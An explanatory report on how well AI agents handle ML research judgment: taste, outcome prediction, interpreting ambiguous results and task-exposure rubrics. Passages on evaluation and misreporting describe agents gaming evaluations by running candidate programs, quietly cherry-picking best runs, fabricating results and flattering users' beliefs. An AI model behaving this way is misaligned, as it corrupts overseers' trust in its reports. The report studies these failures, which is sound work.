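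Real research has requirements that a benchmark leaves out. Wen, Qiu and colleagues mention whether a new method runs efficiently on the available chips and works with a company's existing code. They think the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and running ideas to building evaluations that agents can optimize without cheating. On the team's coding data, for instance, agents ignored the weak model's labels and ran the candidate programs to see which ones worked. Building evaluations that prevent such cheating is slow work for people, and most projects don't start with one, so people still do much of the design.

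### Taste as a saving in computing

Agents that both design and code experiments could win by coding faster, so these projects don't measure design skill alone. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model being tested proposes experiments and draws conclusions, while a coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. The eight tasks resemble research at leading AI companies, and a run ends after 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Taste is measured by how little computing the experiments use, so a model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has a taste of 2x.

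Of 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3x the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15x to 4.37x. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, with about three experts per task from a pool of 24, so stronger specialists might do better. Sherburn keeps the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks suit AI.

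Since December 2025 the computing multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, but the models' final scores double only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. This may be because scores flatten late in a run, so a model whose curve is only slightly higher can pass the expert's final score much earlier. A small gain in quality then looks like a large saving in computing. Even so, *TasteVal* is the strongest support for the prediction that AI will reach expert level in design first, because it compares the design skill of AI and people under a fixed goal.

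### The next step in an open investigation

A researcher trying to find out why a model does badly on a benchmark has no score for ranking the possible next steps. To test Claude's judgment in this situation, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether their proposed step or the researcher's was better.

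| Moments | Model | Model's step judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 129 where the researcher took a detour | Claude Opus 4.5 (best in November 2025) | 51% |
| The same 129 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 64% |
| 127 where the researcher's next move was strong | Several models, not reported separately | About 20% |

The 64% doesn't mean that Claude usually makes better choices than a researcher, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had made a mistake. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, the model would beat the researcher half the time only if more than two-thirds of her choices were as poor as the ones Anthropic picked. Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check the judge, and the results show that it didn't simply favor Claude's suggestions.

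Hindsight may distort both figures, however, because the judge knew how the researcher's step turned out, while nobody ran the model's alternative. Knowing that a step failed makes almost any alternative look better, and knowing that it succeeded makes alternatives look worse. The comparison between models is more trustworthy because they faced the same moments under the same judge, and the gain of 13 points in five months is a real sign of improvement. These results suggest that AI still trails people at choosing the next step when there is no score for it, as the five properties would predict.

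### Guessing which ideas will work

A researcher with good taste wastes fewer runs because she can guess in advance which ideas are likely to fail. Several studies have tested whether language models can do this.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could pick which of two ideas from conference papers had done better on the papers' benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool that searched older papers, GPT-4.1 chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, it got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). The experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to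 27 pairs (60%).

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, and it picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. As with the loss curves, a model trained on enough outcomes could learn a judgment that nobody had written out as rules.

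Models also need to predict how large an effect will be, since correctly predicting a tiny gain is of little use. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts ML contests. They ran the changes and asked five current models to predict each new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49), and all five models underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would improve on an average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. Accuracy also varied between tasks, from an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to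 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

The 82% may overstate the models' ability. Bansal and colleagues wanted a spread of outcomes, so they asked for changes meant to worsen the score as often as changes meant to improve it. A researcher normally chooses among ideas that are all supposed to help, and these are probably harder to tell apart.

Records of past experiments seem to help more than a better model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gathered 2,653 experiments from nine projects that together used about 172,000 hours of H100 time. They measured predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the experiments in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the truth. Giving Claude Opus 5 earlier results from the same project raised its average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. On one project, Wang and colleagues compared 13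 models:

| Information given to the model | Weakest of 13 models | Strongest of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| No past experiments | −0.36 | 0.62 |
| Past experiments | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The weakest model with records did better than the strongest model without them. Records from other projects also helped, but less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five pretraining projects. The gain in actual results was smaller. When the models chose 24 experiments over eight rounds, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with records from the same project than without records, and 11.6% larger with records from other projects.

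This supports the coverage explanation, since the models mostly lacked the outcomes of particular experiments, including the unsuccessful ones that papers usually leave out. Wen, Qiu and colleagues note that agents record every dead end by default, so agents could fill this gap as they work.

### Choosing the problem

All of these studies give the model a goal and a benchmark. It is much harder to test whether a model can choose the goal, because nobody agrees on what a correct answer would be.

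One possible measure of a research idea's value is how much other researchers build on it. An exploratory test checked whether language models could predict this for 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, all from early 2024. Researchers ranked the papers by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. They then gave the models a summary of each paper's core idea, had them choose between pairs, and turned the choices into a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the order, and longer summaries of the methods hardly helped. These models are now about a year old, and nobody measured how well people do the same task. Citations also depend on fame and fashion, so a low score doesn't prove poor judgment.

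In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six current language models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches and on how likely their proposals were to succeed.

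The models did better on directions than on approaches, which seems to reverse the prediction. But matching a broad direction only requires knowing what a field is interested in, and last year's papers are a good guide to that. *IdeaTaste* doesn't score how well models decide which of several popular directions deserves a team's next three months. The models also couldn't run anything, whereas the agents that did well at design in the other projects found good approaches by trying them. The poor result on approaches may therefore show how much agents' success depends on quick feedback. A benchmark that rewards resemblance to human work would also give a low score to a good idea that nobody happened to pursue.

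Wen, Qiu and colleagues question whether agents need taste, because if taste means picking directions that turn out well, trying many different ones might work equally well. This argument is persuasive when a trial takes two hours on one chip, as theirs did. But trying nine research programs that each need three months and a share of the company's computers would take far more time and computing than any team has, so somebody has to choose among them.

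A wrong choice may also go unnoticed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety research includes important "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot. They worry less about failing to find a solution, which researchers would notice, than about being confident in a wrong one. The argument also applies to choosing directions in other ML work, where an agent could pick a question of little value and still produce correct, convincing experiments about it.

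### Faster research without better taste

AI can speed up research a lot even if people keep making all of these choices. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that companies can shorten a researcher's feedback loop without training a model to have good ideas. Agents would write the code, run the experiments, fix small failures, look for anomalies in the data and flag problems. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can score the results or train models on records of people doing them. If so, progress toward AI that does research on its own would be a poor guide to how quickly a laboratory's work is speeding up.

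Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher, gave Gemini 3 Flash a basic description of some experiments, and it wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs (*How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, 2026). He estimates the work would have taken him or a student a day or two, while the model took fifteen minutes and cost less than $1. This is one person's estimate of one job. Raffel supplied the idea, so the speedup didn't depend on the model's research taste.

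Anthropic argues more broadly that most progress in AI is incremental, with major new ideas arriving years apart, and that people who spend most of their time setting directions can each steer far more work. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's working time and agents do everything else without needing her attention, she can steer at most 20 times as much work. If it takes 10%, the limit is 10 times.

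Few companies would have the computing power for that much extra work, though, and taste determines how much a team learns from each run. Suppose agents can prepare 400 experiments a month, the team has the computing power to run about 100, and 20 of the 400 would bring a gain. A random 100 would include 5 of those on average. If someone approved 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the rest, the team would run 92 experiments and find 16 of the 20.

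Better taste also acts like extra computing power in the formula for a company's pace of progress. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, if a model with 2.3x taste designed all of a company's experiments, the ceiling on gains from extra labor would rise from 2x to 4.6x. This assumes that Sherburn's result holds for much larger experiments and that human researchers would otherwise have matched his baseline. Both assumptions are uncertain.

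The argument that AI can speed up research without good research taste is strongest when people's time is the constraint, as with the day or two of work that Raffel delegated. When computing power is the constraint, choosing better experiments helps more than coding faster. AI may already be able to make part of that choice when the goal is fixed. But people still have to decide which goals deserve the computing power, and AI has so far done little to reduce the attention this takes.

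## Can language models interpret ambiguous experimental results?

Researchers choose directions partly based on earlier experiments, and ML results often have several plausible explanations. For example, the filter may have caused the 0.6-point gain in the duplicate-page project, but other explanations fit the same scores.

Variation between random seeds alone can produce a gap of this size. The baseline may also be poorly tuned. If the researcher tried six learning rates with the filtered text but kept last year's setting for the baseline, the extra tuning may have produced the gain. Test questions may also have leaked into the training text, which can create a false improvement or hide a real one. For example, a filter that deletes copies of the test questions could lower the score of a model that is otherwise better.

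She may also have unintentionally changed two things at once. Filtering shrinks the training text, so in a run of fixed length the model trains on each remaining page more often, and that repetition may affect the results more than removing the duplicates does. The metrics may also conflict, for example if the benchmark score rises while arithmetic gets worse.

| Possible explanation | What to do next | Cost |
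|---|---|---|
| Lucky seeds | Train more models of both kinds | Many runs |
| Poorly tuned baseline | Try the same six learning rates on the baseline | At least five runs |
| Leaked test questions | Search the training text for them, then compare scores on the questions that never appear | No new training |
| Two changes at once | Train on a random sample as small as the filtered text | A few runs |
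| Metrics that disagree | Decide which metric matters more | Thought, and perhaps an argument with colleagues |

Interpreting this result well therefore mainly means choosing what to run next. The researcher would probably start by searching for leaked questions, because this needs no training and could make the other experiments pointless.

### How many seeds a small gain needs

Suppose she trained three models of each kind, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5 points. The standard error, which is how far the gap between the two averages typically strays by chance, is

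0.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.41 points

Dividing the gap by the standard error gives t = 0.6/0.41 ≈ 1.5. With only six runs, t has to reach about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the filter did nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from −0.5 to 1.7 points, so the filter could be harmful or very good.

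The result doesn't show that the filter is useless either. Even if the true gain is exactly 0.6 points, three seeds per configuration would give a significant result only about one time in five. The number needed for an 80% chance is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5/0.6)² ≈ 11 seeds per configuration

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. She would need 16 more runs, or 96 machine-hours if each takes six hours. Six runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. If the true standard deviation is 0.8, she needs 28 seeds per configuration. Whether this is worth paying for depends on the decision ahead. She might keep a cheap, harmless filter without more evidence, but not plan a pretraining run around it.

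Agents make the problem worse if they run many experiments and report the best result. Suppose an agent tries ten filters that do nothing, with one run each. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the ten will on average score about 0.77 points above their true mean, a bigger difference than the gain in the example.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for aerospace control problems that has a safeguard against mistaking random variation for improvement. The software first measures how much the score varies between seeds. It then reruns the top few candidates on fresh seeds and counts an improvement only if it is clearly larger than that variation. A program can follow this rule, so variation between seeds is probably the source of ambiguity that takes the least human judgment to resolve. Running more seeds doesn't help with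 a leaked test question or an unfair baseline, which somebody has to suspect first.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle a whole project, including its unclear results. They took one research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, but not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own model use, computing power for experiments and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

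One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other asked for an alarm that detects when a model for tables of data is losing accuracy on new data, without access to the correct answers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper 1, both clear rejections. The problems began after the first ideas and had little to do with code:

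| Stage | What the agents did well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas (the authors had supplied the question) | They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours |
| Design | They planned to compare several approaches | They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Build and run | They completed all the engineering and used hundreds of hours of computing on specialized chips | They spent less than half of their $3,000 |
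| Analyze | They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them | They read failed tests on weak data as findings, and kept going in unpromising directions |
| Communicate | They supplied code to reproduce every result | The writing was dense, and both papers broke the page limit |

The agents were often good at interpreting a single result. In the personality project, the agent checked for an unfair baseline by comparing its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. In the alarm project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent examined the statistics and found an error.

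The agents were much worse at deciding what a result meant for the project. After a few signals from inside the model failed to predict a loss of accuracy, the agent in the alarm project concluded that no internal signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had already told the agent that six failed statistics didn't rule out an advantage. But the agents mostly answered such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agent in the alarm project rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had days left.

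The AI reviews contained the right diagnosis, but the agents didn't use it to design a better experiment, possibly in part because the reviews mixed the fatal flaws with many minor ones and the agents gave them similar weight. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real dataset to test on, but otherwise made similar mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

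Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them toward negative findings. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the main criticisms concerned specific choices of data and reasoning that readers can check in the published reviews. The original authors also chose questions and budgets they thought were feasible. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

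Under the delegation formula, neither project saved time, because the researchers spent time stating the question and reviewing the paper and still had to answer the question themselves.

### Reading an unclear result as a clear one

The agent in the alarm project treated weak evidence of an effect as evidence that there was no effect. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, found the same error in a more controlled test. They gave a language model summaries of invented experiments that compared a special condition with a control, and varied the instructions. The neutral version asked what the data showed. Others asked for complete honesty, for extreme criticism or for any sign that the results were meaningful. None asked the model to say anything false. Balani and Panda collected 30 responses for each combination and counted how often the conclusion was wrong:

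| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Extremely critical | Looking for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, with enough data | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The last row is closest to the researcher's three-seed experiment. Most responses in its final column correctly noted the small sample but then described the result as a credible finding of no effect. That mistake could lead the researcher to drop a filter that works. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

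The top row shows the opposite problem. If a researcher asks for harsh criticism of a solid result, the model may give reasons for doubt that the data don't support. Neutral instructions produced almost no errors and take no longer to write.

Agents that do the analysis themselves also have to choose a statistical method. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces *P-Bench*, a benchmark of 425 tasks in which an agent tests a hypothesis on real scientific data. In one example, GPT-5.4 noticed outliers, used a method that is sensitive to them anyway, and reported a relationship that wasn't there. A rank-based method would have avoided the mistake. The code ran correctly, so no error message would have revealed it. The expert-verified answers could also be used to check models' work when training them in this skill.

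*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gave agents data without the effect they were asked about. When an agent still reported the effect, it had usually either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several statistical models and believed the most significant result. An ML agent can make the second mistake by trying several benchmarks or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) and believing the best result.

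Later evidence is more favorable. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), two leading AI models judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound, whereas 86% passed an AI review in an earlier study. The agents also seemed to choose methods partly because they were sensible, and not only because they gave significant results. But whether the final result was significant depended mostly on how the agents measured employment and whether they adjusted for differences between chains of businesses. An analysis can therefore pass review even though another sound analysis of the same data would reach a different conclusion. An ML researcher has the same problem when she chooses between two reasonable benchmarks.

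Most of these tests used invented summaries or data from other sciences. The statistical problem is the same in ML, but ML researchers with enough computing power can often run more experiments instead of debating the results they already have.

### Selecting results and agreeing with the user

Agents also sometimes misreport what they did. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarizes several studies of this. In *MLR-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of ML research, coding agents produced made-up or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its creators inspected. In *InnovationEval*, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their working notes show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluator removed the selection that went beyond the rules. The agents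 apparently made the same mistake as the one with ten useless filters.

Kirgis and colleagues found no such misreporting in the final papers. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 colleagues they surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick results. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misstated a result, but the main agent, which was told to double-check, caught all five. Misreporting may therefore depend a good deal on the set-up as well as the model.

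A reviewer that reads only the finished paper is a weak safeguard. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that their main weakness was careless experiments. Its AI reviewer, which saw only the agents' papers, favored honest but narrow claims. Agents that narrow their claims, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, could satisfy such a reviewer without learning more about the question.

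Agents may also give up too early. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) found that agents on ML research tasks were impatient, managed resources badly and relied too much on standard patterns of reasoning. It tested older models such as GPT-5, but Kirgis and colleagues saw similar problems with newer ones.

A user's own expectations can also distort the analysis. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how a model can mislead users without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. Its mathematical analysis shows that even a perfectly rational user would tend to become more confident in a wrong hypothesis. For example, if the researcher asks an agent why the filter helped, it may list deleted spam and shorter pages, when she needed to know whether the filter helped at all. She could instead ask for the best explanation of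 the gap and the run most likely to refute that explanation.

### Finding the cause of a crash

Models do much better when the failure is obvious and only its cause is ambiguous. In a case Anthropic describes, training jobs began crashing after a routine upgrade, and an engineer gave Claude a short written description and access to the computers. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took two hours, compared with the two to three days that Anthropic estimates is usual. Assuming eight-hour working days, that is a speedup of 8x to 12x in elapsed time, though nobody timed a person on the same fault.

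There may have been many possible causes, but one run per setting was enough because the job either crashed or didn't. With the filter, each run takes six hours and a single comparison needs about 22 runs. Testing settings one at a time also avoids having to separate the effects of several changes. The case shows how fast a model can search through explanations, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model would suspect an explanation that no test was designed to detect.

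The alarm project provides independent evidence of this skill. Four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem without help. Kirgis and his co-authors surveyed 11 colleagues, nine of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Failures that build up slowly are harder for models to detect. Zhao and colleagues asked models to tell failing training runs from healthy ones using logs from before the failure. When 2% of the training budget remained before the failure, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a failing run as more suspicious than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10% remaining, this fell to between 61% and 67%. Research agents' best scores often stay flat for long stretches, but the models tended to forecast gains that never came.

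Company claims that go beyond such cases are hard to assess. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card for the GPT-5.6 models doesn't mention this. Anthropic says the areas where people still have an advantage include knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The rejected papers' main failures were in these two kinds of judgment.

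### How people check code they did not write

People who rely on a model's analysis also have to know whether the code did what they asked, because an unnoticed bug can be the only reason a result looks ambiguous. O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers, mostly outside computer science, at a US university for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* and looked at records of their conversations with AI tools.

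Most were confident that they could catch errors. Eleven checked code by running it and looking at the output. Only two described testing it systematically, and four relied partly on the model's explanation of its code. O'Brien calls this last method circular, because the explanation may contain the same mistake as the code.

The records contain three cases where this confidence was misplaced. One researcher asked for a program that followed the steps in a published paper. The program smoothed the data over a window twice the right length and failed to remove any duplicate events. The researcher noticed only when O'Brien asked about it. Another asked which of two attention checks for an online study was better, and the model chose based on coding style without mentioning that they did different things. A third asked for a new feature in a program that controlled cameras. The model deleted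 the lines that turned them on, and the researcher discovered the next day that the cameras had recorded nothing overnight.

If the filter in the duplicate-page project deleted nothing, both groups of models would have trained on the same text, and the 0.6-point difference would be noise. The program would still run and the loss curves would look normal, so the researcher might use 96 machine-hours comparing two identical configurations. Counting the deleted pages would catch this in a minute. The cameras were easier to check because missing recordings are obvious.

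O'Brien interviewed her participants in 2024, when most of them copied code from a chat window, and interviews can't measure how often people miss errors. She cites a study in which moderately experienced programmers overlooked the mistakes in 39% of ChatGPT's answers to coding questions. Current agents write better code and can test it, but they also write much more of it. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been working on. Someone in that position could still read a benchmark score, but would struggle to think of the bug or unfair baseline that might explain it.

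## Can a scoring rubric predict which research tasks AI will speed up?

A team could, in principle, combine the properties covered so far into a single score for each task to help decide what to delegate. Labor economists have built such scores for the whole economy. They break jobs into tasks, mostly using the O\*NET database, and have people or language models rate each task with an exposure rubric, which scores how far a technology could do the task or speed it up. A job's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

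### Two rubrics for the whole economy

In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock designed an early rubric for how well work suits machine learning in general. They paid online workers to rate 2,069 work activities on 23 factors, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). These factors include how routine and rule-based the activity is, whether data about it exist, whether a computer can read its output, and how high the stakes are. Repetitive, low-stakes work with plenty of data counts as more suitable.

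This rubric barely distinguishes between occupations. All of them scored between 2.83 and 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, probably because an average of 23 equally weighted factors tends to fall near the middle.

The most cited rubric for language models comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). As Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe it, raters judge whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half at the same quality. A task is labeled E0 if no model can do this, E1 if a model alone can, and E2 if the model needs additional software built on top of it. The labels are combined into three scores, where α counts only E1 tasks, β also counts E2 tasks at half weight, and γ counts both fully. By this rubric, about 80% of US workers have jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed.

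The rubric's threshold is therefore a speedup of at least 2x, which can be estimated with the delegation formula. A task qualifies if s + c/p is at most h/2. Writing the sweep script qualifies easily, but judging the small gain does not.

The formula also shows differences in speedup that the labels leave out. A task with a speedup of 2.1x gets the same label as one with 10.7x. Each task gets one label regardless of who does it, but the change to the loss took the researcher who knew the code slightly longer with an agent (0.92x), while her new colleague had a speedup of 2.7x, so by the rubric's definition the task is E0 for her and exposed for him.

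### What reinforcement learning could teach

Tomei and Klein Teeselink's rubric, first published in May 2026, is about the future. It rates how feasible it would be to build a practice environment in which a model could learn the task by reinforcement learning. The rater first decides whether the task requires a physical body. If it does, as for 43.9% of O\*NET tasks, it scores zero. Every other task gets a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, some of which correspond to the properties in earlier sections:

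| Dimension | What a high score means | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A grader can settle whether the result is right, as when code compiles | Verifiability |
| Simulability | A computer can cheaply imitate the setting | Feedback latency, in part |
| Observability | The model can see the information that matters | Self-contained context |
| Variability | Cases resemble one another and need a narrow range of expertise | Coverage, in part |
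| Sequential depth | The task needs only a short chain of decisions | None |
| Feedback density | Signals arrive early and show which steps went well | Feedback latency |
| Tool access | The model can work through commands, without a screen made for people | None |
| Output tangibility | The task leaves a concrete result to grade | Verifiability |

The index for a task is

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

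so a task with all ones gets 0 and a task with all tens gets 100. Tacit judgment enters only through verification, where a contested professional judgment scores low. No dimension covers the time it takes to explain the task, because a company that trains a model on thousands of practice cases writes the instructions once. A researcher who delegates a one-off task has to explain it herself.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did the main scoring. The model saw each task with its occupation, since drafting a letter means something different for a legal secretary than for a chief executive. Before scoring any dimension, it also had to predict which one would hold the task back. A mismatch between that prediction and the lowest-scoring dimension flagged a possible error in its reasoning.

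Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The occupation-level results correlated at about 0.97 with Gemini's, and the models agreed on whether a task needs a body in about 94% to 95% of cases. The rubric by Eloundou and colleagues seems more sensitive to the choice of rater. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a test in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied it to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels, and their average exposures ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

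Agreement between models shows that the scores are stable, but the models could share the same mistakes. Across all occupations, the reinforcement learning index correlates at 0.85 with β from human raters and at 0.91 with β from a language model. Much of this correlation comes from physical tasks, which score low on every measure. Among non-physical tasks, the index correlates at only 0.38 with the language model's β, 0.005 with its γ, and −0.10 with the human β.

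ML work is almost entirely digital, so the lower figures apply to it. For digital work, the two rubrics measure different things. Their scores differ most on knowledge work such as research and writing, where a language model saves time but the output is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate.

### Why ML work needs a finer list of tasks

Both rubrics take their tasks from O\*NET, whose designers had to cover every job in the country. Its closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks. Epoch AI points out that the first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. It covers both tuning a kernel and finding out why two experiments gave different results, so any single score would be wrong for one of them.

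*Where can AI be used?* (2026) splits O\*NET's tasks into 15,989 smaller activities, groups these into families, and uses data on where people already use AI to predict where else they could. But this method relies on O\*NET's descriptions, which provide little information about a job described so vaguely.

Epoch AI instead wrote its list of more than sixty ML tasks from scratch, using earlier research and brainstorming. Each of the six categories has defined inputs and outputs. The "Run" category, for example, takes in things like a finished benchmark with its supporting software and produces final results. It contains three groups of tasks:

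- monitoring runs, which means watching them, catching problems and getting a failing run back on track
- keeping large clusters of computers healthy and busy
- keeping a model reliable while it serves users.

Epoch AI split a task in two when AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times. It also added detail where a task requires taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do this. Organizing the list by stage of model development, such as pretraining, would have repeated tasks like writing experiment code under several headings.

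Epoch AI's staff then rated each task from 0 to 5, the scale that became AL0 to AL5. These ratings record how much AI already does, while the exposure rubrics try to predict this from the task's properties. The ratings can't explain why AI does one task and not another, but they could be used to test explanations. Someone could score the same sixty tasks for verification, observability and feedback density. If those properties explain how much AI does, the scores should correlate with the ratings, or at least with how the ratings change as models improve. The ratings would need to come from people who hadn't seen the scores.

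Epoch AI also suggests surveying researchers about how much AI helps with each task, which would come closer to measuring speedup. The task list could still mislead a forecaster, because AI systems may not need to do everything that people do. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo on the main findings, since agents might share results in some other way.

An average over the list would also need weights, since a task that fills half of a researcher's week matters more than one she does twice a year. Labor economists often use the importance scores in O\*NET as weights, and *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) warns that even how often people do a task may not match how much time they spend on it.

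### Two rubrics on six ML tasks

The illustrative scores below come from applying both rubrics to six tasks, described at roughly the level of detail in Epoch AI's list. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes.

| | Write a data loader | Tune a kernel | Reproduce a baseline | Design an ablation | Interpret a conflicting result | Choose next quarter's direction |
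|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulability | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Observability | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Variability | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Sequential depth | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Feedback density | 9 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tool access | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Output tangibility | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| **Reinforcement learning index** | 86 | 88 | 68 | 54 | 36 | 17 |
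| **Time-halving label** | E1 | E2 | E2 | E1 | E0 | E0 |

The rubrics agree about the data loader and the last two tasks but disagree about the kernel and the ablation. The kernel has the highest index, but the ablation gets the better label. A language model needs added software to time the kernel code it writes, whereas a chat model can list the parts to remove and the runs to launch for an ablation, and the researcher only has to edit the list. The ablation's index is lower because a list of proposed experiments is hard to grade, and the runs that would show whether it was a good one take hours or days.

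Part of this disagreement has disappeared in practice. Agents that run code are now standard at AI companies, so E2 is hardly a handicap, and the γ measure gives the first four tasks the same score, including the kernel and the ablation. The evidence so far suggests that these two tasks should be scored differently. Agents have made training code dozens of times faster, while the strongest results on experiment design come from projects in which people had chosen the metric in advance.

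The index has the opposite weakness because an average can hide the one dimension that holds a task back. A task with a 10 on seven dimensions and a 1 on verification would also score 88, the same as the kernel, even though checking time alone can cap the speedup in the delegation formula. An index of speedup would need to multiply some of these dimensions or let the worst one set a ceiling. Tomei and Klein Teeselink do this for the physical requirement, which can set the whole score to zero, but not for verification.

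Short task descriptions make both rubrics less reliable. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) notes that a task that sounds suitable for AI may depend in practice on physical access, real-time interaction or exact execution. For example, "reproduce a baseline" sounds like rerunning someone's code. But if the original team tokenized its text slightly differently, or reported the best of five runs, an agent can follow the paper closely and still miss the published score. Someone then has to decide whether the gap matters, which makes the task much more like interpreting a conflicting result.

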